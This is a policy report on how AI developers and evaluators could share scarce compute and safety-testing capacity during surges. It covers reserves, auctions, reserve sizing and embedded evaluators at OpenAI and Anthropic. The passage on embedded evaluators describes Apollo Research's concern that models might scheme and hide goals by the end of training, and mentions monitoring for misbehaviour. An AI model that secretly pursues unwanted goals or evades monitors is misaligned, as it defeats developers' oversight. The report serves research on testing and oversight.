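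Many hospital guidelines gave each patient a single score, which forced different ethical aims, such as saving the most lives and protecting medical workers, onto one scale. If medical workers came first in a single queue, they might take every ventilator, so some guidelines gave them no priority. Pathak and colleagues suggested dividing the supply into reserves, each with its own order of priority. Medical workers could then come first for some of the ventilators and have the same chance as everyone else for the rest. Several US states adopted reserves for vaccines, including Massachusetts, which set some aside for communities that the pandemic had hit hard.

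The order in which officials fill the categories affects which models get tested. Suppose an evaluator has six slots, four for the riskiest models from any developer and two reserved for small developers. It ranks ten models by risk, and small developers made numbers 2, 5, 7 and 9. If the evaluator fills the four open slots first, they go to models 1 through 4, and the reserved slots go to 5 and 7. If it fills the reserved slots first, they go to 2 and 5, and the open slots go to 1, 3, 4 and 6. Small developers get three slots in the first case and two in the second.

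If the evaluator fills the open slots first, they go to models 1 to 4. The reserved slots then go to the next two models from small developers, 5 and 7, so small developers get three slots. If the evaluator fills the reserved slots first, they go to models 2 and 5, and the open slots go to 1, 3, 4 and 6. Small developers then get only two slots, as many as they would have got without a reserve. An evaluator could therefore announce a generous reserve that doesn't change which models get slots, perhaps without realising it.

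If nobody in the group wants a reserved slot, the evaluator should give it to the next model in the open ranking. Large developers might try to qualify through a small subsidiary, which the evaluator can prevent by counting the spending of the whole corporate group.

Reserves do sacrifice some safety. In the example, filling the open slots first means model 7 gets a test and the riskier model 6 doesn't. That may be worthwhile if the ranking is uncertain, or if testing small developers' models reveals problems that evaluators would otherwise never look for. It is harder to justify if the evaluator is confident that model 6 is much more dangerous.

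### Should the highest bidder go first?

In a simple auction for two testing slots, each developer submits a secret bid, and the two highest bidders win and each pay the highest losing bid. If the bids are $5 million, $3 million, $2 million, $1 million and $500,000, the winners pay $2 million each. A developer that wants one slot has no reason to bid less than the slot is worth to it, because its own bid doesn't affect the price it pays if it wins.

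The main argument for charging is that it makes claims of urgency believable. In the example of tests A and B, the evaluator could charge whoever goes first for the delay it causes the other. B would pay 10 to go first and save 20 by avoiding a five-week wait. A would have to pay 20 to save only 10, so it would rather wait. The developers themselves choose the order with the lowest total cost of delay, and neither can gain by exaggerating. Charging would also discourage speculative bookings, and the payments could fund more testers.

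However, bids reflect what a slot is worth to the developer, not to the public. Suppose a rich developer bids $5 million for a test that would prevent $1 million of harm to others, while a start-up can afford only $500,000 for a test that would prevent $50 million. The auction puts the rich developer first. Where testing is voluntary, the start-up may then release its model untested.

An auction could also make the evaluator dependent on a few rich bidders, although paying the money into a common fund would reduce this dependence. If models can't be released until they are tested, a developer might buy a slot to delay a rival. The evaluator could refuse bids for models that aren't ready, but a rich developer with several finished models could still outbid everyone.

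Another option is to let developers bid with points instead of money. Feeding America, a network of US food banks, has used such a system since 2005 to divide donated food. It gives more points to food banks that serve more people in need. An evaluator could give every developer the same number of points each year. Each developer would then have to choose which of its models was most urgent, and being rich wouldn't help. Points wouldn't measure the danger to the public, so they would work best for choosing between models in the same risk group.

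The case for giving priority to the highest bidder is stronger for ordinary compute. A week's delay in getting chips mostly harms the developer that is waiting, and its bid is a fair guide to how much. Safety tests are an exception, because an evaluator with a small budget would have to bid against the companies whose models it tests.

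## How much capacity should be kept in reserve, and who should hold it?

Priority rules determine who loses out in a surge. The losses are smaller if someone has kept capacity free or can quickly recover it from other work. Reserve capacity costs money even when demand is low, so whoever pays for it needs a way to decide how much is enough.

### The newsvendor rule

The standard method for sizing a reserve is the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before he knows how many customers will come. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, much like unused chip-hours. The economist Francis Edgeworth worked on an early version in 1888 while studying how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

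Suppose a developer rents chips for $4 an hour, about the short-term rent for a Blackwell chip in April 2026. If it needs a chip for an hour and can't get one, the delay costs it $40, or $36 after subtracting the rent it saved. One more chip in the reserve therefore wastes $4 in an hour when nobody needs it and saves $36 in an hour when somebody does. If F is the probability that the developer already has enough chips, another chip is worth renting as long as:

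36 × (1 − F) > 4 × F

The two sides are equal when F is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.9, so the developer should rent enough chips to meet its demand 90 percent of the time. If a missing hour cost $4, the target would be 50 percent, and the developer would need no reserve beyond its typical demand. If a missing hour cost $396, the target would be 99 percent.

How much capacity a developer reserves depends on whose costs it counts. If the chips are for a safety test and nine tenths of the $36 shortage cost falls on other people, the developer compares the $4 cost of idle capacity with its own $3.60 share. It then aims to meet demand only 47 percent of the time, so it holds no reserve.

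The rule also applies to testers, although their capacity can only be added in whole teams. Suppose an evaluator receives an average of two urgent requests per fortnight, arriving at random, and each occupies one team for the fortnight. Three teams would be enough in 86 percent of fortnights and four in 95 percent, so a 90 percent target requires four. On average, at least two of the four would have no urgent work.

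### How common shocks change the answer

A shared reserve can be smaller than the sum of separate ones, but only if members need it at different times. Suppose ten developers each need 10 units of compute on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and their demand roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation of their total demand is:

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

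Here σ is the standard deviation of each developer's needs, n is the number of developers, and r is the correlation between any two developers' needs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they rise and fall together. The formula adds the developers' variances, which total nσ², to the covariances between them, which total n(n − 1)rσ², and takes the square root.

In a normal distribution, a level 1.28 standard deviations above the average is high enough 90 percent of the time. The pool needs this much on top of the 100 units of average demand:

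| Correlation | Standard deviation of total demand | Reserve needed for 90% | Chance of a shortfall with a reserve of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 12 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 29 | 29% |
| 1 | 30 | 38 | 34% |

If the developers held separate reserves, each would need 3.8 units, for a total of 38. Pooling saves about two thirds of that when their needs are independent, a quarter at a correlation of 0.5, and nothing when their needs are perfectly correlated. Adding members lowers the reserve needed per member, but at a correlation of 0.5 it never falls below 2.7 units.

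An operator could easily underestimate the correlation by measuring it in ordinary weeks, when no launches or incidents coincide. The bell curve may also understate the risk of extreme weeks. If rival launches pushed all ten developers to 19 units, as in the earlier example, the pool would need 90 spare units, more than twice the largest reserve in the table.

With a correlation of 1 and a reserve of 38 units, even a pool with a 90 percent target would meet more than 98 percent of demand over time. But the unmet demand would fall entirely in the busiest weeks, which may be when developers most need to test new models.

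### Idle, preemptible and optional reserves

The size of the best reserve also depends on what the capacity does while it waits.

| Type | While waiting | When someone calls on it | Equivalent for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing | Starts almost at once | A team with no other assignments |
| Preemptible | Lower-priority work | Starts once that work stops | Staff who can pause research |
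| Option or retainer | Whatever the seller chooses | Starts after an agreed notice period | Prepaid tester-weeks or trained reservists |

An idle reserve is the simplest option but costs the most. At $4 an hour each, 1,000 idle chips cost about $35 million a year. Idle testers also lose practice and may leave for more interesting jobs.

A preemptible reserve costs less than an idle one because its chips do useful work until someone needs them. The University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, runs a system like this. Research groups can buy their own machines, and other users can run jobs on them as guests. When a group submits a job, it interrupts any guest jobs on that group's machines. The centre publishes each machine's recent usage so that guests can avoid those whose owners are busy.

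If guest work were worth $3 an hour, keeping a chip in reserve would cost $1 an hour, and the target under the newsvendor rule would rise from 90 percent to 97 percent. With a correlation of 1, the best reserve would grow from 38 units to about 58. An operator that can interrupt other work cheaply should therefore hold a larger reserve.

An evaluator's equivalent would be staff who build new tests or do research in quiet weeks. They could switch quickly to testing new models because they already have security clearance and know the tools. But if launches cluster for months, the research may never get done, and the evaluator's tests may become too easy for new models.

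With an option, a developer pays a fee for the right to claim capacity at a set price. Suppose the fee is $0.50 for each hour of cover, and using the chip costs another $10, which the seller can use to compensate the customer it interrupts. The option is cheaper than an idle chip if the developer expects to need the capacity less than 35 percent of the time. It is better than having no reserve if the chance of needing it is above about 1.7 percent, because paying $10 to avoid a $40 delay saves $30.

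For the ten developers whose needs rise and fall together, the cheapest plan would be to rent about 12 units above average demand and buy options on another 52. That would give them a reserve of 64 units, compared with 38 without options. These numbers depend on invented prices, but the example shows why a reserve for rare surges shouldn't consist entirely of idle chips.

An option to use reserve chips is only useful if the seller can deliver them. A cloud company might sell rights to the same 1,000 chips to ten developers, expecting that only one will need them at a time. This would fail if a demand surge hit many of the developers at once. Buyers would need to know how many rights the company had sold, and the contract would have to promise actual chips, not a cash payment.

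Evaluators could sell retainers in the same way. A developer might pay for two tester-weeks per quarter, with an agreed notice period and a guarantee that the right specialists would be free. The evaluator could use any unused time to test models that anyone can download. The contract should also require the developer to provide model access on time, because otherwise the developer could end up paying testers to wait.

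For a larger surge, evaluators could train a reserve of former colleagues and the outside specialists mentioned earlier, such as virologists and banks' penetration testers. Their employers would have to agree to release them at short notice. Suppose 20 reservists each train for ten days a year at $1,500 a day. The training would cost $300,000 a year, and calling up all 20 for 15 working days would cost another $450,000. Twenty full-time testers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year.

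Reservists might also be busy when evaluators need them. A model that discovered serious software flaws would create work for banks' security teams, and a disease outbreak would occupy virologists. A reserve should therefore draw on several professions and employers, and its organisers should assume that some people won't come.

### Urgent computing on US supercomputers

In the 2000s, computer scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, the University of Chicago and the University of Washington built a preemptible reserve. Their system, SPRUCE (Special PRiority and Urgent Computing Environment), ran on TeraGrid, a network of US supercomputers. It was for emergencies such as predicting the path of toxic gas from a ruptured railcar, where a late answer is useless. In the paper *SPRUCE*, Beckman, Nadella and colleagues rejected keeping multimillion-dollar machines idle for such events, because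 scientists couldn't afford it.

They used "right-of-way tokens", modelled on the cards that let hospital and fire officials make priority phone calls when the lines are jammed. A token worked as follows:

1. An administrator gave a research team a 16-character code. It specified which machines the team could use, how urgent its jobs could be, and how long the emergency session would last.
2. When an emergency began, a senior member of the team activated the code and listed the colleagues who could submit urgent jobs.
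3. The scientists marked each job yellow, orange or red, in rising order of urgency.
4. Software at the computing centre checked the token and applied the centre's own policy.

The centres could free capacity in four ways. They could put the urgent job next in line, which interrupted nobody but could mean waiting hours or days. They could pause running jobs in memory and start the urgent one almost immediately, but a hardware failure would then destroy both the paused jobs and the urgent one. Saving the running jobs before stopping them was safer but could take 30 minutes or more on large machines. Killing them without saving took only minutes but lost their unsaved work.

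*Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing*, by Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues, describes a machine at Chicago and Argonne where urgent ("red") jobs could interrupt others and all users paid 90 percent of the normal rate in return. On a 20-hour job, that discount is worth two hours. If the job never saves its progress, an interruption loses ten hours on average, so the discount covers the expected loss only if the chance of an interruption is below 20 percent. If the job saves every two hours, an interruption loses about one hour on average, so the discount exceeds the expected loss even if an interruption is certain.

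In May and June 2007, a weather project called LEAD used the system to forecast severe storms. Its software read National Weather Service advisories and activated tokens automatically. LEAD had a limited number of tokens for the whole tornado season, so it had a reason not to treat every storm as an emergency.

The designers recognised that available chips would be of little use to a team whose software didn't run on them. They proposed keeping emergency programs in "warm standby", which meant testing them regularly on each machine and recording the date of the last successful run. Evaluators could do the same by running their tests on a public model every month, so they would already know that the test software worked when an unreleased model arrived.

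Computing centres had little reason to take part in urgent computing. Funding agencies judged them on utilisation and on how much computing they delivered per dollar, and urgent jobs and drills made both look worse. It was also unclear whose allocation the drills should be charged to. Administrators had to let someone outside the centre decide when to interrupt its users. Beckman and colleagues concluded that urgent computing would need new measures of a centre's performance. An AI company that judges its infrastructure team on keeping every chip busy would have the same problem.

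### The COVID-19 consortium

The largest test of emergency computing came in 2020. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how IBM, US government agencies and universities pooled their supercomputers for research on the virus. Discussions began on March 11 and 12. President Trump announced the consortium on March 22, the first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

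Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by April 15 and 100 by May 9. By May 15, 50 projects were active, according to a Department of Energy timeline.

The consortium's founding members offered more than 300 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Within months, it had grown to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops, including over 50,000 GPUs. It eventually supported over 115 projects, on subjects such as drug candidates, airflow and hospital use.

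Scientists judged each proposal's likely benefit, its feasibility and whether it needed a supercomputer. Representatives of the computing centres then matched it to a suitable machine. The energy official Paul Dabbar told the trade publication DCD that the scientific review generally took about three days, compared with about three months for a typical grant. Opening an account at the chosen centre typically took another day or two.

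Within days, the consortium adapted an online system that the National Science Foundation already used to handle nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year. Members agreed in a short statement, rather than a formal contract, to provide computing for free, at their own risk and without liability. An organiser, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, credits these light agreements with letting the work start in days rather than years.

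The consortium's informality also limited its help for companies developing treatments. Without agreements on confidential data and intellectual property, it could support only open, publishable research. A reserve for testing unreleased AI models would need such agreements.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges that diverting machines to the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium delayed other science and increased the workload of the staff involved. The consortium's members had in effect improvised a preemptible reserve during the emergency, using machines that normally did other work.

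It could find so much capacity partly because the pandemic didn't make astronomers or materials scientists need more computing. A reserve shared only by AI companies would lack this advantage when their launches coincided, which would be a common shock like the one in Holmstrom and Tirole's example.

### A permanent reserve that has yet to open

The Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published its plan in October 2021. It proposed a permanent version of the consortium, so that officials wouldn't have to invent the rules during the next crisis. It based the proposal on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the Merchant Marine, civilian aircraft and ships that the US military can call on in an emergency.

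Supercomputing centres would receive money for extra capacity, which they would use for ordinary research in normal times. In a crisis, they would have to hand over much more than that extra capacity. A programme office would set the triggers for opening and closing the reserve, negotiate agreements in advance, and hold at least one exercise a year.

The office and a shared software platform would each cost $2 million a year, and the extra capacity would cost far more. Based on experience with similar arrangements at federal agencies, the Council estimated that the reserve would need 20 percent more capacity than normal, which would cost 20 percent of what an agency spends on computing each year.

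In the example of ten developers, 20 percent would be 20 units, enough to meet the 90 percent target only if the correlation between their needs was below about 0.19. The extra capacity alone would therefore cover independent emergencies but not most rival launches. The plan's requirement for a larger share during a crisis matters more than the 20 percent.

The government had asked for public comments before writing the plan and received seven. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, argued that providers shouldn't be able to opt out if their machines matched a need during an emergency. It also warned that a disaster could disable the reserve, which is a reason to spread capacity across several sites.

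Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, met to discuss how the reserve would respond to a natural gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". Participants still hadn't settled how large a crisis should be to activate it, or whether it should help emergency managers directly or only support research.

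The main obstacle was legal authority. Even during a crisis, getting permission for an agency to join the reserve or share its machines can take months and may require action by Congress or the president. The experts considered technical problems and disputes over data easier to solve. Cohen and Patel recommended securing the permissions in advance and including companies and universities in later exercises.

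The reserve has a pilot office whose members include the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The latest activity listed on the page of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025. The consortium went from first discussions to a running project in about two weeks, but the reserve, its planned successor, was still under discussion almost three years after the blueprint. The urgency of the pandemic probably explains much of the difference, and an AI incident might not create the same willingness to share machines with rivals.

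### Why holders don't use their reserves

A reserve can be large enough and still fail if the rules never allow it to be used. The economist Charles Goodhart told the story of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him, because a local rule says that one taxi must always be waiting at the station. Similarly, a cloud company that had to keep 1,000 chips free at all times could not use them during a surge.

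Banks had a similar problem in March 2020. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had required them to hold buffers of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, so that they could keep lending in a downturn. When the pandemic began, regulators publicly encouraged banks to use the buffers, but most avoided it. A bank that dips into its buffer may have to limit dividends, and investors may think it is in trouble.

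Government support protected many banks from losses during the pandemic, so unused buffers alone don't prove there was a problem. Comparing banks gives better evidence. *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic*, by Federal Reserve economists Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021), found that banks with little room above their buffers cut lending commitments to small and medium-sized firms more than other banks did. The banks with little room apparently preferred to protect the buffer rather than use it as intended.

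Regulators can reduce this reluctance by lowering the requirement. On March 11, 2020, the Bank of England cut the countercyclical capital buffer from 1 percent to zero and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year. Rules for a compute reserve could likewise state which events allow the holder to use it, how far it may fall, and how long the holder has to rebuild it.

An evaluator should sometimes refuse a useful test to keep its last reserve team available. Suppose the test would prevent $10 million of harm, but there is a 30 percent chance that a test worth $50 million will arrive before the team is free again. Keeping the team back is worth $15 million on average, so the evaluator should refuse. If the team could finish sooner and the chance fell to 10 percent, keeping it back would be worth only $5 million, and the evaluator should start the test. An evaluator that can refill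 its reserve quickly can therefore justify using it for less valuable tests, and can also run more tests overall.

### When promised capacity goes elsewhere

A company can also be too willing to use its reserve for products. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

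In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to this amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

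The promise would have been hard to enforce even if OpenAI had intended to keep it. It covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would have shrunk each year. If a company starts with 100 units of compute and triples its capacity every year, a fixed 20 units falls from 20 percent of the total to about 7 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. The four-year period also allowed OpenAI to put off most of the spending.

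A better promise would specify the number of chip-hours per quarter, who can use them, and what happens during a launch, when the product team wants the same chips. It would also let an outsider check the scheduler's records. A rule that safety work can interrupt product work would be a stronger commitment than a yearly average, because the company could meet the average by running all its safety work in quiet months.

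Recent commitments have focused more on people and access. OpenAI's agreement to host six Apollo Research staff for four months is easier to check than a share of compute, because it only requires confirming that the evaluators are there. But their presence doesn't guarantee them enough chips in a busy week.

A reserve for testing might not need to be large. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluation used only 0.8 percent of GPU time on one cluster. Ten times that share would still be less than half of what OpenAI promised, though testing agents takes more compute than the evaluations the laboratory ran in 2023.

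Members of a pool may also keep too little in reserve themselves because they count on borrowing, as the banking models predict. Or several members may count the same reserve. Three developers might each name the same biologist as their backup, for example. Each plan would look sound on its own, and nobody would notice the overlap until all three called her in the same week. A shared register of commitments could reveal such overlaps in advance.

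### Who should hold the reserve, and who should pay?

Developers are the obvious holders of a small reserve for their own retests because they can use it within minutes, they know their launch dates, and the unreleased model never leaves their systems. The OpenAI case shows the weakness of this arrangement, since the people who control the chips also have products to launch. Developers who each hold a separate reserve also lose the savings from pooling.

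Cloud companies already have much of what a preemptible reserve needs, because spot contracts let them take back chips at short notice. They could sell options on that capacity to developers and evaluators. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell their own AI products, and during a surge they might prefer to use the chips themselves. To prevent this, the penalty for failing to deliver would have to exceed what the company could earn from the chips elsewhere.

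A joint body could hold a shared reserve for its members and pay evaluators' retainers, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. It could also collect every member's launch dates without sharing them with rivals. But equal fees would be unfair, because members whose needs rise at the same time as everyone else's require a larger reserve.

Suppose the pool has eight AI developers, whose demands have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and two scientific laboratories, whose demands are independent of everyone else's. All ten have the same average demand and standard deviation as before. The pool now needs a reserve of about 24 units instead of 29. If the body splits the cost in proportion to each member's contribution to the variance of total demand, each developer pays for 2.8 units and each laboratory for 0.6. This gives laboratories a reason to join and developers a reason to avoid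 launching in the same week.

Governments are better placed to cover shocks that hit many developers at once, because they can call on supercomputers and staff from outside the AI industry. The UK's open access call already lets the government pause users' work for urgent national requirements. A government can also take into account harm to the public, which a developer has reason to ignore. The slow progress of the US reserve shows that a government needs legal powers and signed agreements before the emergency. It would also have to decide how much to charge developers, since free help would reward those that had kept no reserve.

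Different kinds of surge call for different holders of reserve capacity. Developers could keep enough for routine retests, a joint body could pay for testers' retainers and reservists, and the government could interrupt other work on public machines when most developers run short at once. Each reserve should have its own trigger for release. Otherwise, developers may wait for public machines before using their own chips.

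## Can demand be spread out, or testing capacity added quickly?

People choose most of the dates that cause surges in testing, such as launches, audit deadlines and reviews. Spreading out these dates could make surges smaller, which would reduce the reserve capacity needed. AI companies already use off-peak discounts to spread demand for compute, but external testing has no equivalent yet.

### Booking tests early

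A developer could book a testing slot months ahead instead of giving evaluators 10 to 14 days' notice of a release, though it might then have to hand over an unfinished model. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models, called checkpoints, since GPT-4, so this is feasible.

In the earlier example, five developers submitted models to two teams on the same day, four weeks before release. Each test took three weeks, so the teams could finish only two before release. With early checkpoints, the teams could run all five tests over nine weeks, then spend half a week checking each final version, which would take a week and a half in total. The first two developers would have to supply a checkpoint ten and a half weeks before release, and the last one four and a half weeks before.

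A model can change a lot in ten weeks, so some results would be out of date by launch. Safeguards can change especially fast, as when OpenAI fixed GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals during SecureBio's test. Testing a model's abilities early and its safeguards late therefore makes sense, as does repeating the ability tests if the model improves sharply in between.

Release dates also slip. If each of four bookings has a 25 percent chance of slipping, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one will. An evaluator can fill the open slot by testing a model from a developer on standby or one that anyone can download.

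Regulators could spread legal deadlines in a similar way. In the earlier Illinois example, starting all eight three-month audits in January would take eight teams. If two developers had a deadline in each quarter, two teams could do all the audits, although a third would be useful in case an audit ran late.

### Keeping launch dates secret

Booking works best if someone can see every developer's schedule, but launch dates are commercial secrets and can affect share prices. For example, Anthropic was preparing to go public in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so investors could have benefited from knowing its launch dates in advance.

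Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other. If two developers exchanged launch dates, each could speed up or delay its product in response. Agreeing to launch in different months would be even riskier, because it could keep finished products from customers. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

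A neutral booking body could avoid most of this by dealing with each developer separately:

1. The developer privately gives the range of weeks in which it expects to have a testable model, and the specialists it needs.
2. The body compares this with the evaluators' calendars and offers a slot, without revealing who else has booked.
3. The developer pays a deposit, which it loses if it cancels late.
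4. The body offers any unused slot to the next developer on a waiting list.

The body would never suggest a launch date or ask a developer to move one. Its staff would need the same ban on share trading as other people with inside information. Developers would still be wise to consult competition authorities first.

Even this system could leak information. With only a few frontier developers, a calendar entry showing that no biologists are available in early May would strongly suggest that a rival is about to launch. The body could also book tests of public models, so that a full calendar wouldn't always mean a launch was near.

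Airport slot allocation is a partial precedent. At the busiest European airports, an independent coordinator assigns take-off and landing slots, and airlines generally have to use a series of slots at least 80 percent of the time to keep it. This rule discourages speculative bookings, but airlines publish their timetables anyway, which makes the coordinator's job easier than scheduling shared AI compute would be.

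The standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could run a booking system. AI companies would fund the body, and it would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. His objection is weaker for a body that only manages bookings, but smaller developers might still suspect it of favouring its funders.

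### Reviews at fixed intervals

An evaluator can also review a developer on a regular schedule, regardless of what it is about to release. If five developers each release six models a year, a three-week test of every model takes 90 team-weeks, all tied to launches. A four-week review of each developer every quarter takes 80 team-weeks, and a half-week check of each release adds 15. The total rises to 95 team-weeks, but only 15 are tied to launches.

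METR's pilot risk reports show how a regular review can support a later test. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from the pilot instead of starting from scratch (METR, 2026). The updated answers were useful because METR's standard software tests gave no stable result, as the score depended heavily on how METR's staff detected and treated suspicious runs.

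A longer review can also cover questions that a test of one model can't answer. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, ETV Bharat reports.

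The main weakness of a fixed schedule is that a model can become much more dangerous between reviews. The UK AI Security Institute suggests extra tests when a model exceeds the previous best, gains new tools, or becomes more capable because of outside research. These triggers make sense, but some would bring surges back. If researchers published a technique that improved every model, all of them would need a new test at the same time.

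### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Embedded evaluators follow a model while the developer is training it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outsiders access like an employee's. The table shows what they had agreed by late November.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI approves |
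| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors detect it | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and in 2027, how it uses the results in release decisions | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", with few details |
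| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's, with details still undecided |

The OpenAI details come from Zvi Mowshowitz, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

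Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

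METR submitted a report of about 100 pages for its review of Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

**The case for embedding.** Apollo Research is concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model might learn to hide such goals by the end of training, while earlier checkpoints might still reveal them. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. The paper also argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for hidden scheming, and that outsiders can build expertise across several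 companies.

Apollo's best argument on surges is about timing. Pre-release tests need a nearly final model, so each day of testing can delay the launch, whereas an assessment of the training run can happen while training continues. Apollo plans to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard, but the timing argument doesn't depend on its views about scheming.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months for one developer. Doing the same at five developers at once would take 30 people. One team of six visiting them in turn would need 20 months, and by the end its findings about the first developer would be 16 months old. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office in May and aimed to have at least ten there by the end of the year. It also has staff in London.

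Embedded staff are also hard to move during a surge. Apollo notes that a developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines, but this doesn't stop an evaluator from remembering an algorithm she has seen. A rival might therefore refuse to admit her the following week. Giving each developer its own embedded team loses much of the benefit of pooling. The loss is smaller than it would be in a simple queue, because an embedded team can do much of its work before the launch.

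Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects to OpenAI's terms for evaluators. She says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

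Tomek Korbak worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired him. He was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

These limits would also make the evaluators less useful in a surge. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* confirms that Apollo's agreement covers only specific models and periods. If OpenAI finished a different model during those four months, Apollo's team might be on site but have no right to test it, and OpenAI would still need another evaluator before release. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

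Under their "embedded evaluator" partnership, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year including computing, $2 billion would pay for 800 of them over that period. METR, by comparison, has fewer than 50 staff, so spending on that scale could transform the field if the companies can find enough people. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture will work with other developers too.

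Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for safety evaluation. On the day the companies announced the deal, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems not to meet this standard, since Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with it in December 2025 and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money.

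### Shared tests and secure access

Some measures add testing capacity without adding testers. The fastest is to give evaluators better access, such as a separate connection for each one. A developer can also run an evaluator's tests on its own machines and send back the results. Apollo says developers could start trying this immediately. It saves time, but the developer can see the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator can't easily adapt them to what it finds.

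Developers want to protect their systems, and evaluators want to keep some test questions hidden. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine ways to give outsiders secure remote access to a model's internal workings. Remote access could reduce travel and security checks during a surge, but engineers would have to build and test the systems for it beforehand.

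Developers can also test each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models in 2025. This gave each company access to tests it hadn't designed. Such an exchange would be harder with unreleased models, and if both companies were about to launch, neither would have much staff time to spare.

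Evaluators could also share results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying to run much the same benchmarks. They often publish only a final score, which the next group can't build on. Its authors are developing a common format for detailed results. They estimate that reusing each result even once on the most expensive benchmarks would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined.

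### Smaller tests

Evaluators can often drop most of the questions from simple question-and-answer benchmarks. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help evaluators tell which model is better.

| Type of test | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, a broad set of language tests | 100 to 200 times less compute | Nearly the same ranking of models |
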